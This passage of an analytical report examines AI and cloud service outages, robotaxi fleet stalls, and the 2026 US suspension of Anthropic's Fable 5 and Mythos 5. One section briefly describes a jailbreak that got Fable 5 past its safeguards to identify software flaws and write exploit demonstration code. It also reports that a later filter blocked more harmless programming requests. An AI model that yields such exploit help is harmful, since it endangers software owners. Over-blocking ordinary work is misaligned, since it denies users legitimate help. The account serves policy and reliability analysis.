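A customer couldn't have predicted this order from the companies' names or market shares. Notebookcheck notes that outsiders can rarely tell which providers share infrastructure. A contract that requires a provider to disclose its main suppliers would help, though the provider could switch suppliers later.

Ticong recommends testing a backup by temporarily removing the main model from a workflow. Employees should then be able to finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding their prompts or waiting for an engineer. For an agent, the test should start in the middle of a task, because a backup model may lack the conversation so far.

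### How often providers are down

Notebookcheck collected the availability figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published for the 90 days to 4 September 2026. The last column converts them into hours.

| Service | Published availability | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100% | 0 hours |
| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude's API | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
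| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |
| Claude's website | 99.4% | 13.0 hours |

Codex did not work all the time during those 90 days. OpenAI's own postmortems describe failed Codex requests on 19, 23 and 25 July. On 23 July, some API customers also had errors over almost seven hours, yet the published figure allows for only 1.3 hours of downtime in the whole quarter.

Partial faults probably explain much of this. Suppose 10% of requests fail for three hours. A company that counts any fault as downtime would record 180 minutes, while one that weights downtime by the share of failed requests would record 18. A company that counts only complete outages would record none. OpenAI cautions that its figures are averages across all models, subscription tiers and types of error, so one customer's experience can be much worse. The companies may be counting different things, so the table can't show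 that OpenAI's API is eight times as reliable as Anthropic's.

The companies also rate the severity of their own failures. OpenAI labeled its 3 September incident "minor", although IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) describes users who couldn't open ChatGPT or log in. Notebookcheck found that complaints on Downdetector rose before the official notices appeared. An agent that checks a status page to decide whether to retry may be acting on old information.

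Despite these flaws, the figures give a rough idea of how far the failures are from being independent. If ChatGPT and Claude's website failed independently at the published rates, they would be down together for about 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, they were down together for at least 34 minutes. But that date stands out because it was so bad, so it can't be used to estimate how often providers usually fail together.

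Smaller overlaps must often happen by chance. Notebookcheck counted 60 incidents in OpenAI's log from 1 July to 3 September. If each had lasted an hour and they were scattered at random, a three-hour Claude outage would have had about a 14% chance of overlapping at least one. Trouble at two providers on the same morning is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

### Counts by outsiders

Outside trackers avoid the problem of self-reporting but introduce other errors. Downdetector received 25 times as many reports about ChatGPT as about Claude on 3 September. On Pulsetic, however, reports peaked at 185 an hour for Claude and 11 for OpenAI. Such counts partly depend on how many people use a service and where they report problems.

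Pingoru lists 36 Azure outages since November 2024, but two entries describe the same login errors on 15 June 2026, and another concerns GitHub, a separate service that Microsoft owns. The list omits the faults of 29 May and 29 September that disrupted OpenAI's models on Azure. IsDown's *Microsoft Azure OpenAI Outage History* (2026) lists an outage that began with a faulty certificate in Switzerland as lasting seven months, presumably because somebody forgot to close the entry.

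The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. The database has two entries for 3 September. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* includes Gemini among outages "confirmed by the companies", though Google had confirmed nothing. OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates the event to June 2024 and mentions a possible link to Azure. A researcher could easily mistake this entry for a record of an earlier event, because ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did fail together in June 2024, as Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reported. Anyone who uses databases like this to estimate how often services fail together should first check each entry against the companies' logs.

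### From a small change to a large outage

Postmortems are much better evidence of an outage's cause than its timing is, because the people who write them can read the internal records. They often describe a small fault that other systems then made worse.

Amazon's postmortem of the AWS outage on 20 October 2025 traces the outage to a program that maintained the list of internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. Several copies of the program ran at once as a safeguard. One copy was running late and replaced the current list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list during a routine cleanup, which left no addresses. From 06:48 UTC, software that tried to reach the database couldn't find it.

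Engineers fixed the database in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual servers didn't fully recover until 20:50. That system relied on the database to keep track of its machines, and when the database came back, it had to renew contact with so many at once that it fell behind. Perplexity, an AI search engine, was among the services that went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS. An agent could have lost its search tool or its stored files even if its model was still working.

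Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 started with a change to database permissions. A query that built a list for detecting bots began to return duplicate entries, which doubled the list's size. Cloudflare sent the list to its servers around the world, where the software that read it crashed because it could accept at most 200 items. Many people couldn't reach ChatGPT or Claude, even though nothing was wrong with the models.

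Cloudflare rebuilt the list every five minutes, and at first some versions were correct, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Its engineers initially suspected an attack. An agent would have been even less able to tell whether to wait. Switching model providers wouldn't have helped if both providers were behind Cloudflare. Most of the tool servers that Sohail had reached a few months earlier were also behind it.

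Retries prolonged the Azure OpenAI fault of 29 May 2026. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Microsoft's first account gives this sequence, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:39 | A service that distributes requests runs short of memory, and requests fail in several regions |
| 12:17 | Engineers disable the faulty component |
| 12:40 | The service begins to recover |
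| 14:40 | Engineers find that a surge of retries has overloaded the system again |
| 16:30 | They identify the source and move its requests to separate servers |
| 17:05 | The outage ends |

The retries came from another Microsoft service, which the company trusted and hadn't limited strictly enough. The relapse accounted for at least a third of the outage. Companies therefore need to apply retry budgets, of the kind Brooker recommends, to their own services as well as to their customers.

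Four months later, on 29 September, Azure OpenAI failed in Sweden after an update cleared a service's caches at the busiest time of day. Programs that normally read the caches queried a shared service directly instead, raising its traffic to about 20 times the usual level. Amazon's website had failed in much the same way around 2001. In the Azure outage, an automatic health check made the problem worse by restarting any server that couldn't reach the database. That left fewer servers to handle the load, so more of them failed the check. Microsoft tried adding capacity, without success. Nearly six hours into the outage, engineers changed the health check, and service recovered in 18 minutes.

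Model providers can also go down when their clouds fail. OpenAI (2026) traced its 23 July outage to an unnamed infrastructure provider, whose automated maintenance had removed network routes by mistake. After traffic recovered, the provider's denial-of-service protection began to drop legitimate traffic, which caused a second outage. The provider was almost certainly Microsoft. *Microsoft Azure outage* (w.media, 2026) describes faulty maintenance automation that removed routes from Azure's West US region on the same day. A customer who used Microsoft's Copilot as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both.

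The outages in five OpenAI postmortems, from 4 March and from 14, 19, 23 and 25 July, all began with a planned change, maintenance or routine automation. These five may not be representative, since OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and may be more willing to explain some kinds than others. Researchers need a company's full records to estimate the share of outages due to each cause. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used such records to sort 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Its reviewers agreed closely on the categories, so outsiders could probably apply the same scheme if providers published enough detail.

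### Zones that fail together

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power, cooling and network connections. Many customers keep copies of their systems in three zones so that the other two can take over if one fails. If each zone were down 0.1% of the time and they failed independently, two or more would be down at once for less than two minutes a year.

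Ordinary faults can affect several cloud zones at once. On 24 April 2026, a flawed update caused a failure in one zone of Azure's East US region, and problems spread to the other zones as demand shifted. The outage lasted almost 12 hours and mainly prevented customers from creating or changing servers. A customer who planned to start new servers in another zone as a fallback might therefore have been unable to do so.

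A thunderstorm caused a joint failure in the West US 2 region on 29 May, the same day as the Azure OpenAI fault, though Microsoft doesn't link the two. The storm cut utility power, and the backup generators started as planned. But cooling equipment in more than one zone shut itself down, and the servers then turned off to avoid overheating. Some services took 22 hours to recover. The zones' cooling systems were separate but shared a weakness, much like the pumps at Sequoyah.

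On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Two of the three zones in the UAE region went down, and recovery took months. Systems that keep copies across three zones and need a majority to agree before accepting a change can't accept changes after losing two zones, at least until someone reconfigures them.

Separating zones by several kilometers makes it unlikely that one fire or flood will reach two of them, but an attacker can choose to hit both, so the usual calculation doesn't apply to an attack like this. The chance of losing a second zone depends on how many drones the attacker has and how good the air defenses are, and neither can be inferred from past failure rates. The beta factor model would need a wartime value of beta, and nobody has the data to estimate one.

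The damage also lasts longer. A company can reverse a bad update in hours, but it has to rebuild a burned data center and replace its equipment, possibly while the fighting continues. A fallback designed to last an afternoon, such as port staff scheduling cranes by hand, may not be sustainable for months.

The strikes also weaken the case for a backup in a neighboring country, since Iran hit sites in both countries. A customer in the Gulf would have needed a copy outside the range of the conflict, but rules that require some data to stay in the country may forbid that. For governments that want AI services to run on their own territory, local data centers reduce a foreign provider's leverage but put more of the country's essential services within reach of its enemies. Iran didn't own these sites or have legal authority over them, yet it could cut off everyone who relied on them.

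### When Starlink fails

Uncrewed military craft often depend on a single company's network. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. SpaceX blamed internal software that runs its core network. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front and that units had flown missions without video feeds.

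The outage was an accident, unlike SpaceX's decisions about where Starlink works, which give it leverage over its users. But for a drone crew in the middle of a mission, the effect was much the same as being cut off deliberately. A second Starlink terminal would not have helped, because thousands of satellites and all the terminals relied on the same software. A crew needed a radio link, another company's satellites, or a drone that could complete its flight or return without instructions.

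## Case reports: driverless cars that lost outside help

A driverless car can stop where it is, which seems to give it an easier last resort than a drone has. Stopping usually works when one car has a problem, because other drivers can go around it. But in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, many cars from one fleet stopped at about the same time and became a hazard themselves.

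### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

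A Waymo car sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then waits for the answer. The assistant can advise the car what to do but doesn't steer it. Waymo says it adopted these checks out of caution early in its deployment.

The timeline below comes from a filing by Waymo (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. The one exception is the mayor's message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

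| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope well |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |

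Experts cited in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo says the requests arrived but its staff couldn't keep up. More than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself, which fits Waymo's account, but the same could have happened if the mobile network had failed and recovered.

### How a queue of requests grows

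Suppose four assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer eight a minute. On a normal evening, the cars send four requests a minute, and most get an answer at once. In a blackout, they send ten a minute, so the queue grows by two cars every minute.

| Minutes since the blackout | Requests sent | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
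| 10 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 240 | 60 | 7.5 minutes |
| 60 | 600 | 480 | 120 | 15 minutes |

Demand is only 25% above capacity, but after an hour a car that needs a quick check has to wait 15 minutes at the junction. A fifth assistant would stop the queue from growing but wouldn't shorten it. If requests fell back to four a minute, the original four assistants would need another half hour to clear the queue.

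A real queue can grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests, or faster, because traffic at the junction changes while a car waits. An answer may then arrive too late to use, and the car may have to send another request. If cars had to do this after a quarter of the answers, the queue would grow by four cars a minute instead of two.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor handling of requests might have contributed. Smith has found that robotaxi companies often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Photographs also showed robotaxis blocking one another. If five are stuck in one lane, answering the third car's request doesn't help until the first two have moved. Assistants should therefore first help cars that are blocking others, even if those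 cars asked later.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43 cars. If they work in shifts, each operator on duty covers more than that. This ratio works only while the cars need help at different times.

### Delays to ambulances and fire crews

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. Some accounts misreport this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says the total includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. The total doesn't measure how long cars blocked the road, and Waymo declined to give the city that information.

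According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

When a Waymo car is stuck, fire crews can call the company and ask a remote operator to move it. But the surge in requests that left cars stuck also slowed the hotline for emergency services. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

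Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo kept its service running for almost an hour after the surge began, which supports this view.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since changed how it handles blackouts in two ways. It can mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests about dark signals. Its staff also get an alert when such requests suddenly increase. In the example above, 20 cars would be waiting if the alert came after ten minutes, and 120 if it came after an hour. Waymo also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

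Koopman called the blackout a preview of what will happen in an earthquake. Marking a blackout area presumably works only if the cars can receive the message. If an earthquake also brought down the mobile network, they might get neither the message nor an answer to their requests.

Regulators have done little in public about the San Francisco event. Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the state was looking into it. The commission questioned Waymo in January but doesn't seem to have published any findings. Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the city's hearing, thought the company's support system was adequate for everyday use but not for a disaster. The city has little power to act on that view, because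 state agencies regulate most of what Waymo does.

### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. The service is China's largest and has had more than 1,000 cars in the city. Police began receiving reports at 20:57, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

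*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Lu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos online showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind.

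Much less is known about the cause than about the effects.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Cars stopped in the road and couldn't move | Police, in an official statement |
| A "system failure" was responsible | Police, as a preliminary judgment |
| At least 100 cars stopped | A traffic officer, in a video |
| There was a "network issue" | An automated message in Lu's car |
| The cars lost contact with Baidu's central systems | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, as the likeliest explanation |
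| Baidu's cloud system failed | Press reports |

The officer's estimate comes from a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, states the cloud explanation as fact. TechNode's earlier *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported only analysts' suggestion that a fault in cloud communication or in the software might have triggered a safe stop.

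Baidu hasn't publicly explained the failure. Its customer service told another passenger that the network was at fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), but the phone agent may have been repeating a script. Either a lost connection or a faulty software update would explain why so many cars stopped together, and Baidu would need to fix each differently.

As in San Francisco, passengers had the most trouble getting help when the most people needed it. One heard from customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, but another reported that the system repeatedly cut off the emergency call and that it took more than 20 phone calls to get through.

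### The halt to new permits

In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to other cities. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their safety. The report relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage* noted that Reuters couldn't immediately verify it. The government had also paused permits for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

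The review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Cities are still issuing them. On 4 December, 毛 (2026) reported in *Momenta获颁长沙自动驾驶汽车测试号牌，Robotaxi版图再添一城* that Momenta had received permission to test in Changsha. A mandatory national safety standard for automated driving will take effect in July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

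Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in stages. Residents saw its cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers, and by August people could book rides in three outer districts. In September, FintecDaily found that bookings worked in one of these districts but often went unanswered in another. Under Apollo Go's revised terms of service, passengers now accept network failures, lost communications and power cuts as known risks.

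### When many cars stop together

In San Francisco, the staff who help the cars were overloaded, while in Wuhan the cars may have lost contact with the staff altogether. More staff could have shortened the delays in San Francisco but would not have helped cars that couldn't reach them.

Stopping becomes more dangerous as more cars do it. Suppose an ambulance has to pass through ten junctions, each with a 0.1% chance of being blocked by a stopped robotaxi. It then has a 1% chance of meeting at least one blocked junction. If the chance at each junction rises to 5%, the ambulance has a 40% chance of meeting one. A designer who tests the safe stop on one car at a time will miss this effect.

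A single car can also do serious harm. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. When a whole fleet stops, crews have a harder time taking another route or getting someone to move the car.

These two incidents show that one failure can stop much of a fleet, and that this has happened to leading companies in both the United States and China. Case reports like these can't show how often it happens, and less is known about smaller events. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked well in earlier, smaller power cuts. FintecDaily mentions that several Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan in July 2024 and caused a traffic jam.

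The incidents also don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do, but that comparison only covers crashes, so it wouldn't count a patient who died because an ambulance arrived late.

### Should the cars decide for themselves?

The best argument for giving the cars more autonomy is that they had already crossed thousands of traffic signals that were dark. Power cuts are also predictable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that California loses power "all the time". A car that can cross dark junctions without confirmation from a remote assistant doesn't depend on how many assistants are free or whether the network is working.

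Smith also argues that if a driverless car waits for help in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't stop, it is probably better classified as level 3 than level 4. A level 4 car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith therefore wants a minimum standard for what counts as a "minimal risk condition".

There are also good reasons to keep human confirmation. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and cars can misread hand signals and other police directions. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) describes a Waymo that drove into a crime scene in Los Angeles and couldn't follow an officer's directions to leave. More autonomy also creates a different common cause of failure. If the software misjudges a certain kind of junction, every car in the fleet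 may make the same mistake, whereas a human assistant might notice it.

Whether a car should wait for confirmation before crossing depends on how long the answer will take. Suppose that crossing without confirmation has a one-in-200,000 chance of causing a crash that would do $2 million of harm. The expected harm is $10. If a waiting car does $1 of harm a minute on a quiet street, it should request confirmation only if it expects an answer within ten minutes. On a fire truck's route, where waiting might do $20 of harm a minute, the limit is 30 seconds. A rule to wait for as long as necessary is therefore a poor one, but a car that requests confirmation because it can't judge the risk of crossing will have trouble calculating a time limit.

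The car can reduce the harm by pulling over before it waits. Zhu said the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded, so it was apparently still able to drive. If cars can pull over without permission, they can continue to request confirmation even when the queue is long. Pulling over requires roadside space, which an elevated road may not have, so a car may need to check that it can reach its assistants before driving onto one.

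## Case reports: access withdrawn by governments and companies

The robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan were stranded unintentionally. When a government or company withdraws a service on purpose, there is no fault to repair and retrying does not help. Access returns only if that party or a court reverses the decision. The best-documented case involving AI began on 12 June 2026 and lasted 18 days.

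### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organizations that used it for cyber defense. Three days later, the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

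The timeline combines Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026), and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
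| 12 June, early | According to a US official, the administration spends hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 13:00 | According to an Anthropic source, the government gives the company 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 17:21 | The Commerce Department's letter arrives, with immediate effect |
| 21:26 | Amazon's cloud service posts a notice that it is revoking access for all users in all regions |
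| About 22:00 | Fable 5 is offline |

Anthropic therefore had between four and a half hours and most of a day of notice, depending on whose account is right, and its customers had none. A source on Anthropic's side told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign of concern, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks. A source close to the company also said that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

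### Two accounts of the reason

The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the government's case on X. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports him as saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order when Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos.

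Anthropic answered that the jailbreak exposed nothing special. It repeated the researchers' tests on eight less capable models, including two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, and all eight could write the same demonstration. It also argued that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop every company from launching any model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was disproportionate.

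The public evidence on what the jailbreak could do favors Anthropic, although Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. The government hasn't published its own evidence, and the jailbreak may not have been its only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more. If mistrust over that list led to the order, fixing the jailbreak quickly might not have prevented it.

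Others blamed Anthropic's publicity, which had stressed how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license to export something. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether this method can apply to a model that people use over the internet.

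The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. It also relied on the idea of a "deemed export". If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The department had previously held that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it, and had classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

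The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules on deemed exports still don't cover finished programs. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, went further. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes a post in which he wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict online access at all.

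Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department on 18 June for its evidence and its criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether it had followed the public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

If using a hosted model counts as an export, the US government can withdraw an American provider's model from all its foreign customers with a private letter. A customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. The legal doubts did not delay the cut-off. The government threatened criminal and civil penalties in its letter, and Anthropic complied the same evening while publicly disagreeing.

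### How customers coped

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers had an immediate fallback. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, and told users that the other Claude models still worked. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that Notion, a notes and documents app, switched its customers' agents from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 for nearly 19 days. Notion announced the change, but customers still had to check whether instructions tuned for Fable 5 worked with the weaker model.

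Opus 4.8 began to return errors 73 minutes after Anthropic announced the suspension, according to the log kept by IsDown (2026). IsDown recorded no cause. Customers moving from Fable 5 could have overloaded Opus 4.8, but IsDown also recorded several faults in Claude models earlier that week and none on the next two days, when many former Fable 5 users were presumably still using Opus 4.8.

Other customers were hit harder. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting tools for lawyers, has some Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Lawyers wrote the complaint to persuade a judge, and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Any competitors who used Fable 5 had lost it too, so Legion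 would mainly have fallen behind firms that used other providers.

Users of Mythos 5 had no equal substitute, because weaker models lacked the abilities that made it valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was testing them. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access in the middle of vital research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days.

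*When Fable got pulled, only 10% of my stack noticed* is one developer's cheerful account of losing access to Fable 5. Cheaper and local models, several of them Chinese, had been doing about 90% of the work, while Fable 5 handled diagnosis and planning. The account is good evidence that this arrangement is possible, but not that it is common, since people who coped well have more reason to write about it. Fable 5's share of the value was probably larger than 10%, because the developer thought the best model was worth paying for on diagnosis and planning.

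Some companies may not have known they were exposed. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for software that automatically adopts the newest model and for fallback settings that still pointed to a suspended one.

### Waiting or switching

On 12 June, nobody knew how long the suspension would last. A customer with a tolerable fallback had to decide whether to wait for Fable 5 or pay to move to another provider. Mathematicians call this the ski rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how long the season will last.

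Suppose a company loses €5,000 a day by using the weaker model, and moving to an equally good one would cost €50,000. A safe rule is to move once the losses equal the cost of moving, which takes ten days. If access returns on the fourth day, the company has lost €20,000, and no other choice would have been cheaper. If access returns after 18 days, the total cost is €100,000, whereas moving at once would have cost €50,000. This rule never costs the company more than twice what it would have paid with perfect foresight.

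The rule depends on the company finding an equal replacement and moving quickly. It also does not account for what the company learns along the way. By 18 June, for example, Herrera and Nolan had reported both that talks had reached an impasse and that an Anthropic executive expected the models back within days.

### What returned, and on what terms

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the letter kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government had begun restoring access to some users before others, the kind of selective access that Woodward and Rogoyski warn about.

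Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier pre-release access to powerful models, staff to help test them, and computing power for its research. The government's power to deny access thus also led to more monitoring, though reports of misuse reveal much less than access to all customers' traffic would.

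Fable 5 was also more restricted than before. A new filter blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A weaker model may therefore handle some steps of an agent's long task, and the notice helps only if the agent's software records it.

The truce hasn't settled who gets access. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for powerful models in early August but declined to publish it. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing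 body*. That month, the EU's cybersecurity agency finally began testing Mythos 5, but The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the agency didn't have Mythos 5.1.

### A customer acts against its provider

Four months before the export order, the US government had used its power as a customer against the same company, Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. After a meeting on 24 February failed to settle the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", and made the designation on 3 March, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's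 models.

The label barred defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which a canceled order alone would not have done. No American company had received the label before. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk in the near term, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* describes a second challenge in a Washington appeals court.

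The government also depended on Claude, which weakened its leverage as a customer. The military reportedly used Claude during strikes on Iran around the time of the dispute, and in July Chatham House cited reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

### Companies that cut off customers

In June 2025, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of its direct Claude 3 capacity from Windsurf, a company that makes AI coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, wrote on X that his company had received less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch conference that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power.

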